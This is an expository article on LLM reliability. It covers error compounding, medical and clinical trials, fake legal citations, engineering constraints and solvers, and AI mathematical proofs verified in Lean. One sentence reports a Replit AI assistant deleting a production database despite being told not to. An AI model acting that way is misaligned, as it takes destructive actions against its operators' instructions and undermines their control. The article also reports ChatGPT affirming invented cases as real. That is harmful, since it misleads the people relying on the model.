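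Aircraft makers can't run three billion hours of tests either. They combine tests with an analysis of how each part can fail, and add backups for the parts that matter most. Nobody can yet break an LLM down into parts with known failure rates. An LLM could in principle be reliable enough to fly an aircraft without anyone being able to demonstrate it. Engineers can still use an LLM inside a larger system if a simpler part prevents the dangerous outcome whatever the model does. For example, a barrier could close the bridge when a scale registers too much weight.

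### Errors over many steps

LeCun's argument about accumulating errors, which he has made in talks since 2023, starts from similar arithmetic. If a model makes an unrecoverable error with probability e at each step, then

chance of no error in n steps = (1 − e)ⁿ

He uses this for tokens, where e is the chance that the next token takes the answer outside the set of correct ones. The same formula applies to the steps of a longer task.

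| Error per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | almost 0 |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

LeCun concludes that systems that generate text one token at a time cannot be reliable over long outputs. His conclusion depends on the assumptions that errors are independent and that the model cannot correct them.

Errors are often not independent. Suppose a model gets 1% of all steps wrong, but all its errors occur in a tenth of its tasks, where it gets 10% of steps wrong. Over 100 steps it then completes about 90% of its tasks without an error, compared with 37% if the errors were spread evenly. But dependence can also lower the success rate, because one mistake can lead to others. Rabanser and colleagues cite Microsoft's Bing Chat, which became erratic during long conversations in 2023 until Microsoft limited their length. In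 such cases, e rises with n, and success falls faster than the formula predicts.

The assumption that errors are permanent is weaker still. If a check catches a share c of the errors and the model fixes them, the error rate per step falls from e to e(1 − c). With an initial error rate of 1%, catching and fixing 90% of errors lowers the rate to 0.1%, which raises the chance of success over 100 steps from 37% to 90%. Current models correct some of their errors. DeepSeek's R1 could count the letters in a word by spelling it out and checking each one, and most agents in the Princeton tests recovered when their tools failed.

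However, an agent that refunds the wrong amount doesn't get the error message that a failed tool usually returns. The poor discrimination on GAIA suggests that agents often can't tell which tasks they have failed. Some errors also can't be undone. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite being told not to.

LeCun's formula is therefore a poor general law, but a fair approximation for steps that nobody can check or reverse. Even for those steps, it does not predict a plateau. If the chance of error at each step is e, the chance of success falls to one half after about 0.69/e steps, so a model that makes a tenth as many errors can do jobs about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

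### Medical advice to the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reports a randomized trial. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. The researchers asked 1,298 people in the UK what might be wrong and what to do, on a scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants had to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all of which newer models have since replaced. The control group used whatever else they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

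When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did as well as the people using the models at choosing an action, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

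Much of the loss occurred in conversation. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the exchanges closely and found that the user's first message left out important information in 16 of them. The models also made mistakes. Two people sent GPT-4o or one of the other models nearly identical descriptions of a bleed around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. The model was not robust to rewording, and an error like this could be fatal.

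The trial shows that a model's score on a medical test is a poor guide to how well it will help the public. It doesn't show that people would get the same results with current models, which may ask better questions. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with patients simulated by an LLM. The simulated patients did better than the human participants, so developers who test new models this way could easily miss the problem.

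### A safety net for clinicians

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) found a benefit from one of the same models, GPT-4o, in a different role. The study compared 39,849 visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi, Kenya. Some clinicians had a tool called AI Consult, which sent their notes to GPT-4o as they worked. It showed a green mark if the model found no problem, a yellow one for advice the clinician could ignore, and a red one for a warning the clinician had to read before continuing. The clinician always made the final decision.

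Independent physicians then reviewed records of the visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. They made one fewer diagnostic error for every 18.1 visits, or about 5.5 fewer per 100. If that is a 16% reduction, clinicians without the tool made diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits, and those with it in about 29%. The same calculation gives treatment error rates of about 55% and 48%. These rates are high partly because the clinics are busy and have limited diagnostic equipment.

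The benefit to patients is less clear. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of the patients whose clinicians had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant. Several of the researchers work for OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, although the physicians' ratings are a more objective measure than the clinicians' praise for the tool.

Penda had also audited the model's comments on 100 sets of clinical notes from an earlier version of the tool. Reviewers could assess 99 of the comments, and rated 85 as good or outstanding, 14 as neutral and none as harmful. By the 3/p rule, finding none in 99 shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3% of comments are harmful. Penda's clinics see more than 1,000 patients a day, so a rate just below that limit could still mean almost 30 harmful comments a day. In the later study, staff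 reported no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm. Zero cases in roughly 20,000 visits, about half the total, would put the rate below about 1 in 7,000, but only if staff noticed and reported every case.

### Invented citations in court

In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered yes. The underlying model is long out of date, but judges in several countries have since found invented citations in other filings. Counting these filings doesn't give an error rate, because the count includes only those that someone caught and nobody knows how many lawyers used an LLM and filed accurate citations.

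The harm was avoidable, because anyone with access to a legal database can look up whether a case exists. Checking whether a brief describes a real case accurately takes much more work, so errors of that kind are more likely to go unnoticed.

People without a lawyer may have no practical way to check legal advice. Rabanser and colleagues mention a New York City chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. They also describe a man who bought a full-price Air Canada ticket to attend a funeral after the airline's chatbot told him he could claim a discount later. The airline refused to pay and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay damages. The man used the chatbot in 2022, and it may not have been an LLM, but the tribunal's reasoning applies equally to companies that use one.

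### Hazard analysis for robots

Before a robot works near people, safety engineers list the ways it could hurt someone and write requirements to prevent them. This is difficult for a household robot that takes spoken instructions, because nobody can list every instruction in advance. *ARGOS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLMs could help, mainly using DeepSeek-V3.2, which now has successors.

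In one example, a robot is carrying hot soup while a child plays nearby. An unaided model may well identify the risk of hitting the child, but often misses that an emergency stop could spill the soup and scald them. ARGOS addresses this in two stages:

1. Software picks out the important elements of the scene, such as the child and the delivery, and looks up their physical properties in a set of rules written by experts. The model then works out how these properties could combine to cause harm.
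2. The model receives the robot's specifications and the relevant parts of safety standards, and writes a requirement. For the soup, this was to limit how hard the robot brakes while it carries something hot.

The researchers leave detailed technical parameters to a later engineering step because, they say, LLMs tend to hallucinate them. They expanded 48 starting scenarios into 365 hazards. Human judges and Gemini 3 Pro both rated the hazards from ARGOS above those the model produced alone or when prompted to reason through the physics step by step. This suggests that the missing physical information mattered more than a lack of reasoning. But this was a laboratory comparison using the researchers' own measures, and a better list of hazards can still omit the one that injures somebody. An engineer would also want to know how many serious hazards every method missed.

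### Comparison with human error

People also make mistakes, and in some jobs they make many. If clinicians make diagnostic errors in about a third of visits, refusing to use a model until it never errs would leave patients worse off. The relevant comparison is between people's errors with the model and their errors without it. By that standard the model helped in Nairobi, but in the Oxford trial it didn't help, and people did worse with it on one measure.

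The similarity of errors matters as well as their number, and a model's errors may be more alike than people's. Penda has more than 100 clinicians, who trained and practised separately and have different gaps in their knowledge. If they all rely on one model, an error it makes about a drug can affect every clinic on the same day. A second check is also less useful when it misses the same errors as the first. If a doctor and a model each miss 20% of dosing errors, 4% get past both when their misses are independent, but 20% do when they miss the same ones.

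This problem may have affected the Kenyan study. Physicians' ratings of the visits showed a 13% reduction in treatment errors, while GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 22% reduction. The two OpenAI models may apply similar standards of care, so GPT-4.1 rated changes suggested by GPT-4o favorably. Using one model to check another may therefore catch fewer errors than their separate error rates imply.

Human checking also has weaknesses. In the Oxford trial, 34.0% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, compared with 38.7% of those in users' final answers, so users were hardly able to filter out the wrong suggestions. Experts can make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which an LLM improved physicians' diagnoses only slightly. In both, the AI alone did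 better than the doctors using it.

Penda had similar trouble with its first version of AI Consult, which clinicians had to open themselves. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. The later version ran automatically and interrupted only for serious problems. The reduction in errors grew after Penda began encouraging clinicians to use it. The share of visits that began with a red warning fell from 45% to 35% during the study, which suggests that clinicians were also learning to avoid the mistakes.

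Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent needs to be more reliable the more it does without supervision. An agent that completes 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, but it would be unacceptable working unsupervised. Even as an assistant, it is useful only if its supervisor can recognize the failures. A programmer can run the code that an assistant has written, but a patient with a severe headache who is told to lie down in a dark room has no comparable way to test that advice.

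## Physical laws and engineering constraints

Many engineering answers have to satisfy an equation that a program can check. If a beam rests on two supports and carries 20 kilonewtons (kN), the forces at the supports must add up to 20 kN. An answer in which they add up to 21 kN is wrong, however plausible the rest is. Critics say LLMs do not satisfy hard constraints like this one. They are right about a model on its own, but much less so about a model that engineers have connected to other software.

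### Likely tokens and exact rules

At each position, a model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Because exp(z) is always above zero, every token keeps some probability, including tokens that break the rule. Developers can divide the scores by a temperature below 1, which concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, or discard all but the few most likely. Both methods suppress unlikely tokens, which aren't necessarily the wrong ones. If the model's most likely value for the force at a support is wrong, the model will make that mistake nearly every time.

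Pretraining doesn't supply the rule either. The loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next in the text. If that token is "10" and the model gives it 90%, the loss is the same whether the other 10% goes to "11" or to "10,000". A model can still learn to get the sum right nearly always, because most texts do. Later training can also reward correct answers, but training only makes them more probable.

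A numerical solver works differently. A finite element program divides the beam into many small pieces and turns the laws of equilibrium into a system of equations, K u = f. Here f holds the loads, K the stiffness of the pieces and u the unknown movements. A common type of solver starts from a guess for u and improves it until

‖f − K u‖ / ‖f‖ < ε

where ε is a tolerance that the engineer chooses, such as 10⁻⁸. If it can't get there, it stops with an error message. The tolerance applies to the divided-up version of the beam and to the loads that someone typed in. With pieces that are too large, or the wrong load, the solver will find a very precise solution to the wrong equations.

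### A beam with a unit error

Suppose that a steel beam spans L = 6 m and carries F = 20 kN in the middle. The stiffness of the steel is E = 200 GPa. The second moment of area, I, which measures how well the shape of the cross-section resists bending, is 2,000 cm⁴. The middle of the beam sags by

δ = F L³ / (48 E I)

One cm⁴ is 10⁻⁸ m⁴, so I is 2 × 10⁻⁵ m⁴ and the beam sags by 22.5 mm. If the design rules allow a sag of at most 1/360 of the span, or 16.7 mm, the beam does not meet them.

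Now suppose that a model does the conversion with 10⁻⁶, which is the right factor for cubic centimetres and probably more common in its training text. It writes that I is 2 × 10⁻³ m⁴ and gets a sag of 0.2 mm, so the beam seems to pass. Most of the obvious checks miss the error:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| The support forces add up to 20 kN | Passes, because they don't depend on I |
| The units in the formula come out as metres | Passes, because the model labelled the wrong number m⁴ |
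| The solver meets its tolerance | Passes, because it received the wrong I |
| The sag is within the limit | Passes easily |
| Software, not the model, converts the units | Catches the error |
| I is possible for a beam of this size | Catches the error |

The last check uses simple geometry. If the beam is 20 cm deep, no part of its cross-section is more than 10 cm from mid-depth. With an area of 28 cm², its second moment of area (I) therefore can't exceed 28 × 10² = 2,800 cm⁴, but the model's figure amounts to 200,000 cm⁴. An experienced engineer would probably notice the error, but a program will detect it only if someone has written the check.

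### Complaints from three fields

*LLMs4All* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviews the use of LLMs across academic disciplines and lists what the models still can't do in each. In physics, it points to partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as heat or stress vary over space and time. It says that LLMs can't perform accurate numerical simulations or ensure that conservation principles are obeyed, though a later passage says only that the models usually fail at such tasks.

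One of their complaints concerns numerical stability. A simple program for heat spreading along a rod divides the rod into pieces of length Δx and moves forward in time steps of Δt. It works only if

α Δt / Δx² ≤ 1/2

where α measures how fast heat spreads in the material. With larger time steps, small errors grow at every step until the temperatures are absurd. For steel and 1 cm pieces the limit is about four seconds, and halving the pieces cuts it to about one. A model that copies a time step from a similar script can easily exceed the limit. Another complaint is about boundary conditions, which state what happens at the edges, for example whether the end of the rod is insulated or sits in ice. The same equation has a different solution for each.

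These complaints rest on old numbers, such as the scores of two 2024 models on FEABench, a test of setting up finite element simulations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recalled 80% of the features that a simulation needed but only 22% of their properties, and GPT-4o did no better on properties.

In chemistry, Ye and colleagues say that molecular properties are hard to learn from limited data because a small change to a molecule can change them abruptly. They also say that only experiments can confirm a model's proposals, and that some of its suggestions may be dangerous. But they list complex reactions among the problems that LLMs could help with. One hard constraint on reactions, the conservation of atoms, is easy to check. If a model leaves out the 2 before O₂ in the equation for burning methane, CH₄ + 2O₂ → CO₂ + 2H₂O, counting the atoms on each side reveals the mistake. However, the count doesn't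 test the reaction mechanism, the series of steps by which methane burns, so a model could balance the equation and still describe the wrong steps.

In engineering, they say that LLMs struggle to keep units consistent and to satisfy physical constraints and boundary conditions, and that even a small error in a parameter can cause a failure. They add that a model can't directly observe how a material behaves in a particular factory, so it can't weigh fatigue, cost and ease of manufacture as an engineer would.

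### Newer tests

*SimuVerity* (2026) tests whether agents can build working models in Simulink, a program in which engineers connect blocks to simulate systems such as controllers. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest of the six systems, with 42.86, followed by GPT-5.5 with 41.72. The other four scored between 1.60 and 28.40. The top two models now have successors.

Across all six, the agents delivered a file in 84.43% of runs, the file ran in Simulink in 68.65%, and it qualified as a real implementation of the engineering task in 47.85%. About three in ten of the files that ran didn't qualify, and a program that only checks whether a file runs would have accepted them all. The averages include two very weak systems, so they understate what the best agents can do, but even the best scored less than half the maximum.

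The agents did somewhat better at producing the expected output than at building something that keeps working when conditions change, which gives some support to the complaints about stability and boundary conditions. On average, the systems scored 38.46 for output quality, 27.69 for coping with the full range of operating conditions, and 27.82 for dynamic response and recovery. These scores don't measure how often a current model gets a reaction mechanism right.

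A model's score also depends on how the test defines success. *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (2026) criticizes earlier tests of computer-aided design (CAD) for comparing each part with a single reference shape. Many different brackets can carry the same load, so such a test marks down good designs that look different, and it can give a high score to a bracket that resembles the reference but would break. Older scores based on resemblance may therefore be too low or too high. The paper's own benchmark has 50 design briefs, 20 for single parts and 30 for assemblies, drawn from sources such as patents, supplier datasheets and engineering standards. Each brief sets requirements, such as an outer diameter of exactly 25.4 mm for a tube, and finite element analysis tests whether the design meets the physical ones.

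### Connecting a model to formal methods

Engineers can enforce some constraints from outside the model, most simply by restricting its output with a grammar, a set of rules for what counts as well-formed text. Before each token, software sets the probability of every token that would break the grammar to zero and rescales the rest. This guarantees the form of the output. Ye and colleagues report that on one set of tasks, 18.2% of the scripts that GPT-4-Turbo wrote for the 3D program Blender contained syntax errors. A grammar could remove most such errors.

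A grammar can't guarantee that the content is right. Chemists often write molecules as strings in SMILES notation, in which "CCO" is ethanol. The string "C(C)(C)(C)(C)C" is well formed, but it gives one carbon atom five bonds, and carbon normally forms four. Stricter rules could forbid this, but a grammar can't determine whether 2 × 10⁻³ or 2 × 10⁻⁵ is the right value for a beam.

A second way is for the model to write the input for a solver. The model turns "a 6 m steel beam with a load in the middle" into a file, and the solver does the calculation. Ye and colleagues describe LangSim, which lets researchers set up simulations of atoms in ordinary language, and MechAgents, in which several LLM agents plan, write and correct code for problems in elasticity. With a good solver, the result satisfies the equations in the file to the stated tolerance. The complaint that LLMs can't perform accurate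 simulations then matters much less, because the solver performs them. The solver would still miss the unit error if the model converted the units before writing the file.

In the third arrangement, a simulator in the loop, the results go back to the model so that it can revise its design. *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026) describes such a loop for parts with more than a thousand design parameters. One of them is a stent, the small tube that holds an artery open. In each round:

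1. The LLM writes up to three short files, each of which sets the values of the parameters for one candidate design.
2. Other software builds the shapes, divides them into elements, solves the equations and scores the results.
3. The LLM reads the results as text, organized by the named features of the design, and proposes new candidates.

The LLM has no part in scoring the designs, so it can't invent a good score. If the scoring covers every requirement, each design that passes has met them all in the simulation. But repeated trials can also push designs toward failures the simulation doesn't check for. If it tests a strut for stress but not for buckling, the loop may keep thinning the strut until it would buckle in reality.

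Ye and colleagues suggest using the same kind of loop for training. A model would write many simulation setups, a solver would run them, and developers would train models on the results. This would turn parts of engineering into checkable tasks, like code with tests, so there is reason to expect improvement even where scores are low today.

The fourth way is to build the physics into a separate neural network. Ye and colleagues cite the physics-informed networks of Raissi and colleagues, which they describe as language-driven, although these are not language models. Such a network takes a position and a time and returns, say, a temperature. Developers train it with

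loss = mismatch with measurements + λ × mismatch with the equation

where λ sets how much the equation counts. This penalizes broken physics directly, which an LLM's loss does not. It is still a soft penalty, though, so the trained network satisfies the equation approximately, and only near the points where the training checked it.

Some constraints can go into the structure of the network instead. If a beam can't move at either end, developers can define its movement at position x as

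u(x) = x (L − x) N(x)

where N is the network's output. This is zero at both ends whatever N is, so no amount of bad training can break that constraint. The rest of the beam still depends on how well the network has learned.

Writing a limit into the prompt is weaker than any of these methods. Chen and colleagues include the robot's maximum braking force in their model's prompt, which makes a sensible requirement more likely but can't rule out one that exceeds the limit.

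### Posing the right problem

None of these methods checks whether the model has posed the right problem. The 6 m beam sags by 22.5 mm if its ends can rotate freely on their supports, which exceeds the limit of 16.7 mm. If the supports clamp the ends, the formula changes to F L³ / (192 E I) and the beam sags by 5.6 mm, which is within the limit. A solver can compute either case to eight digits, but the calculation can't establish which one matches the building, so someone has to look at the drawings or the bolts.

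In *MechFoundry*, Luo, Conte and colleagues (2026) also give this step to the model, using an agent that decides which analysis an object needs and then carries it out. They ran it with Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 everyday and technical objects in ten categories, with an instruction for each. They also compared their numerical method with conventional finite elements on 50 generated objects. This tests the solving well, but it wouldn't reveal a badly posed problem, because both methods would still agree. For example, an analysis of a chair could put a person's full weight on the seat but omit the case where they lean back on two legs, and recognizing that omission takes knowledge of how people use chairs.

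Human engineers also choose the wrong supports and forget load cases, which is one reason they review each other's work. A model has read far more about chairs and beams than any one reviewer, so it may well be good at listing load cases. But a missing case doesn't produce an error message, so the reviewer has to think of it independently.

### The Novelty Horizon

A much stronger claim comes from Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*. They argue that LLMs cannot generate valid scientific data beyond their training distribution, and that larger models, more data and better prompts won't change this. A task is beyond the horizon if it meets at least one of three conditions:

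- It requires an output outside the convex hull of the training data.
- It requires causal reasoning that the correlations in the training data don't contain.
- It concerns something that became known only after the training data ends.

Kimuya and colleagues base this partly on what they take to be limits of the architecture, two of which are out of date or irrelevant. The first is that a model can't plan, look ahead or backtrack within a single forward pass, the computation that produces one token. Even if that is true, a reasoning model makes thousands of passes before it answers, and each can use what the earlier ones produced. In the stent loop, GPT-6 Astra can also drop a design after reading the solver's results and try another. The second is that any appearance of planning repeats patterns from the training data. Even if it does, a search that finds a better stent is still useful.

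The other is that a model can't use information beyond its context window, which they put at 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could already take in a million tokens in 2024. Agents don't need to fit everything into the window. In the stent loop, the full results, which cover every point of the mesh at every moment, stay in a separate workspace where the agent can query them with Python. Kimuya and colleagues also used short prompts, so the length of the window can't explain the failures they found.

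The first condition has a deeper problem, which is that almost nothing new falls inside the convex hull of a dataset with many dimensions. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region without dents that contains them all, like the area inside a rubber band around pins in a board. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 examples with 1,000 independent measurements each. A new example has a 999/1,001 chance of falling within the range of the earlier ones on any one measurement, but only about a 14% chance of doing so on all 1,000. The hull is much smaller than the box formed by those ranges, so the chance of falling inside the hull is even lower.

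Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that with more than 100 dimensions, new data almost never fall inside the convex hull of the training data. Neural networks routinely do well on such data, so being outside the hull can't by itself make a task impossible. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replies that most new examples do lie inside the hull in a network's last hidden layer, but he also finds that closeness to the training data predicts accuracy better than being inside the hull does. That fits the common observation that models do worse on unfamiliar material, but it doesn't support the sudden collapse at a boundary that Kimuya and colleagues predict. They also assert that their own experiment lies outside the hull without calculating whether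 it does.

The experiment used a short circuit in which diodes limit the voltage. Kimuya and colleagues asked a model to write a program that would generate data for the circuit, once giving it only the basic voltages and currents and once giving it the full procedure. They then compared the generated data with real measurements. They name the model as GPT-5.2 "as of March 2024", but OpenAI didn't release even GPT-5 until August 2025, so it isn't clear which model they tested.

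| 2.5-volt supply | Voltage | Current |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | 0.913 V | 8.462 A |
| Model, basic prompt | 2.501 V | 50.014 A |
| Model, full procedure | 0.0535 V | 4.893 A |

The basic prompt didn't mention the diodes, so an engineer would probably have got the voltage wrong too. The result with the full procedure is better evidence that the model's program did not reflect how the circuit works. The voltage was about 17 times too low, and it tended to fall as the current rose, whereas the voltage across a simple resistance rises with the current.

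Kimuya and colleagues rely most on a different result. They compared the resistance in each dataset with voltage divided by current. The two agreed to within about 10⁻¹⁷ ohms in the model's data but differed by about 0.006 ohms in the measured data. The researchers conclude that the model can't represent voltage and current as separate, noisy measurements. But they had prompted the model to compute the resistance, and the program did so by dividing the voltage by the current. The resistance must then match that ratio, apart from rounding, however noisy the measurements are. They also state in their appendix that the program added independent noise to the voltage and the current.

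Their physical benchmark is also doubtful. They judged the data by a "Modified Ohm's Law", which they expected to explain more than 95% of the variation in the real measurements, but it fitted those measurements slightly worse than a flat line at the average voltage. The resistance it gave, 0.001 ohms, was the lowest value they allowed the fitting program to choose.

A more basic problem with the study is that nobody can produce real measurements of a circuit without measuring it. A physicist without access to the circuit could also only simulate it, and the study had no human participants, so it can't show how much better a physicist's simulation would be than the model's. The practical warning is still sound, because a model asked for experimental data will produce numbers that look like data, and nobody should publish them as measurements.

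Kimuya and colleagues accept that a circuit simulator would probably help an LLM with standard circuits. They count an LLM with a simulator as a different kind of system, so their conclusion covers only LLMs without such tools. For a new kind of circuit, they argue, the model still couldn't choose the right equations, and the simulator would make a wrong choice look convincing. Their worry about whether the model can set up the problem is reasonable, but they didn't test it. A test would give a current model and a group of engineers the same unfamiliar circuit and simulator, then compare both sets of predictions with measurements.

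## Results that can be checked and results that cannot

Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone with a calculator can confirm in seconds that 83 × 97 is right. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap. It matters for LLMs because a model that is usually wrong can still be part of a reliable system, as long as a program or procedure, called a verifier, checks each answer and removes the wrong ones.

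### Many attempts and one check

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63% for 100 attempts, 95% for 300 and 99.3% for 500. One success is enough, but only if the verifier can identify it among the 500 attempts. By contrast, an agent working through a long task becomes less likely to succeed as the number of steps grows, because every step has to be right.

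So the verifier must almost never accept a wrong answer. The table assumes a model that is right 1% of the time and a verifier that accepts every right answer.

| Wrong answers that the verifier accepts | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 20 | 17% |

A verifier that wrongly accepts only 1% of bad answers would be excellent for a model that is usually right. But if a model gives 99 bad answers for every good one, about half of the answers the verifier accepts will be wrong, even if it accepts every good answer.

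The check also has to be cheap. On average,

cost per right answer = (cost of an attempt + cost of a check) / p

If a model gets one attempt in 100 right and each attempt costs $1, a right answer costs about $101 when a program checks each attempt for a cent, and $40,100 when a specialist has to spend $400 worth of time reading each one.

Finally, the errors have to vary from one attempt to the next. A model could average 1% on a hundred problems by always solving one and never solving the other 99. In that case, 500 attempts at each problem would still solve only that one. Rabanser and colleagues want agents to be consistent, but consistency doesn't help if an agent gets a problem wrong every time.

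### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematicians have a verifier, Lean, that comes close to meeting these requirements. Lean is a programming language in which a person or a model writes both a theorem and its proof as code. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, you can write the numbers as 2m and 2n and show that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from Lean's axioms or from theorems it has already checked. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

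The kernel establishes only that the proof proves the statement in the file, so people still have to read that statement. The Calderón problem asks whether electrical measurements on the surface of an object determine how well each part of its interior conducts. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) points out that OpenAI's published Lean proof about this problem shows the answer can be no for certain very irregular materials. OpenAI's proof doesn't cover the theorem in the paper's title, which concerns smooth materials that conduct differently in different directions. Someone who heard only that AI had "solved Calderón" could easily confuse the two results.

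Readers also have to check what a proof assumes. In late November 2026 Axiom Math announced a Lean proof extending a recent result in number theory. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that the code passed an independent check but relies on three extra axioms, which stand in for theorems from the literature. If one of those axioms doesn't match the published theorem, the conclusion may be false even though Lean's kernel accepted every step.

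### From test questions to open problems

The research organization Epoch AI built the FrontierMath benchmark from problems whose final answers a program can check, and put the hardest in Tier 4. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, then solved the one problem that no AI had yet solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

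The two scores come from different sets of problems. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a corrected set of 43, part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. These errors can't account for the rise, because even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, the best model at launch would have solved less than a tenth of the rest.

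A more serious reason for doubt is that OpenAI paid for the original benchmark and had access to almost all of its questions. Open problems avoid this difficulty because nobody has an answer to leak. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, OpenAI announced in May 2026 that an LLM had resolved a fairly well-known open problem for the first time. The problem was Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

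Announcements like this don't give a success rate, which requires a fixed list of problems, a fixed budget for each, and a report of the failures. One case from the summer gives an idea of how much failure a single success can involve. Anthropic's staff asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the points where a certain function equals zero. All 650 ideas from the first round failed. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that on a second try, Claude coordinated about 60 subagents for a day and a half. The two rounds took 31 million tokens of output. Claude didn't prove the hypothesis, but Anthropic says Claude raised the proportion of these zeros known to satisfy it from 41.6% to 67.2%. Two of the company's mathematicians examined the argument, and Claude and another employee produced a Lean version that passed a standard validation tool.

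On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations of fluid flow. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) says that OpenAI put its results fully into Lean. Hours before the announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had described his own progress with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, which built on a programme started by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution in November. Lean can confirm a proof of this kind, but it can't determine who deserves credit for the ideas.

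On 6 October, OpenAI published hundreds of results. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) counts 722 manuscripts, while Understanding AI counts 706 significant results. Many of the results, but not all, came with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that those without them could contain errors, so it is not yet established that hundreds of the results are correct.

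Outside mathematicians have made the most progress with the formalized results. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* lists several who wrote their own Lean proofs. For example, Alex Kontorovich gave a direct proof of one result about the Riemann zeta function, and Sela Navot and Jeroen Zuiddam independently extended a bound on the speed of matrix multiplication to other number systems. Progress on the other results is limited by how much time people have to check them. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* describes mathematicians with thousands of pages of AI-generated proofs to work through.

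### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the function

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and extended it to all complex numbers s except 1. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. The zeros control how far the number of primes up to x can stray from a standard estimate. If none has a real part above θ, the error is at most about x^θ, leaving aside factors that grow more slowly.

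OpenAI's October release included a proof that no zero has a real part above 11/12, and a stronger version that lowered the limit to 7/8. A limit of 7/8 allows an error of about 10⁷⁰ in the estimated number of primes up to 10⁸⁰, while Riemann's 1/2 allows only about 10⁴⁰. The October result was therefore still far from proving the full hypothesis, and Anthropic had said that the technique behind its summer result could not prove it. On 20 November Alpöge released a proof that he and Claude had developed by another method. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, called it a "very big leap forward" from the October result, which had itself shocked him.

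The proof was a Lean library of about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, with a four-page note. The next day the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative certified it (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics). Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes some of the checks, and unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) describes others, including those by Andrew Sutherland at MIT.

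| What could be wrong | What the checkers did |
|---|---|
| The theorem differs from the real hypothesis | Compared it with Mathlib's statement, using two independent tools |
| The proof assumes something unproved | Confirmed that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms |
| The kernel has a bug | Ran several independently written checkers, two of which have formal proofs of their own soundness |
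| The code interferes with the checker | Checked an inert export of the proof instead of the original files |

The first check is convincing because neither Alpöge nor Claude wrote the statement. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described adding it to Mathlib more than a year earlier. The proof also covers the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions, but not the broader conjectures that sometimes go by the same name.

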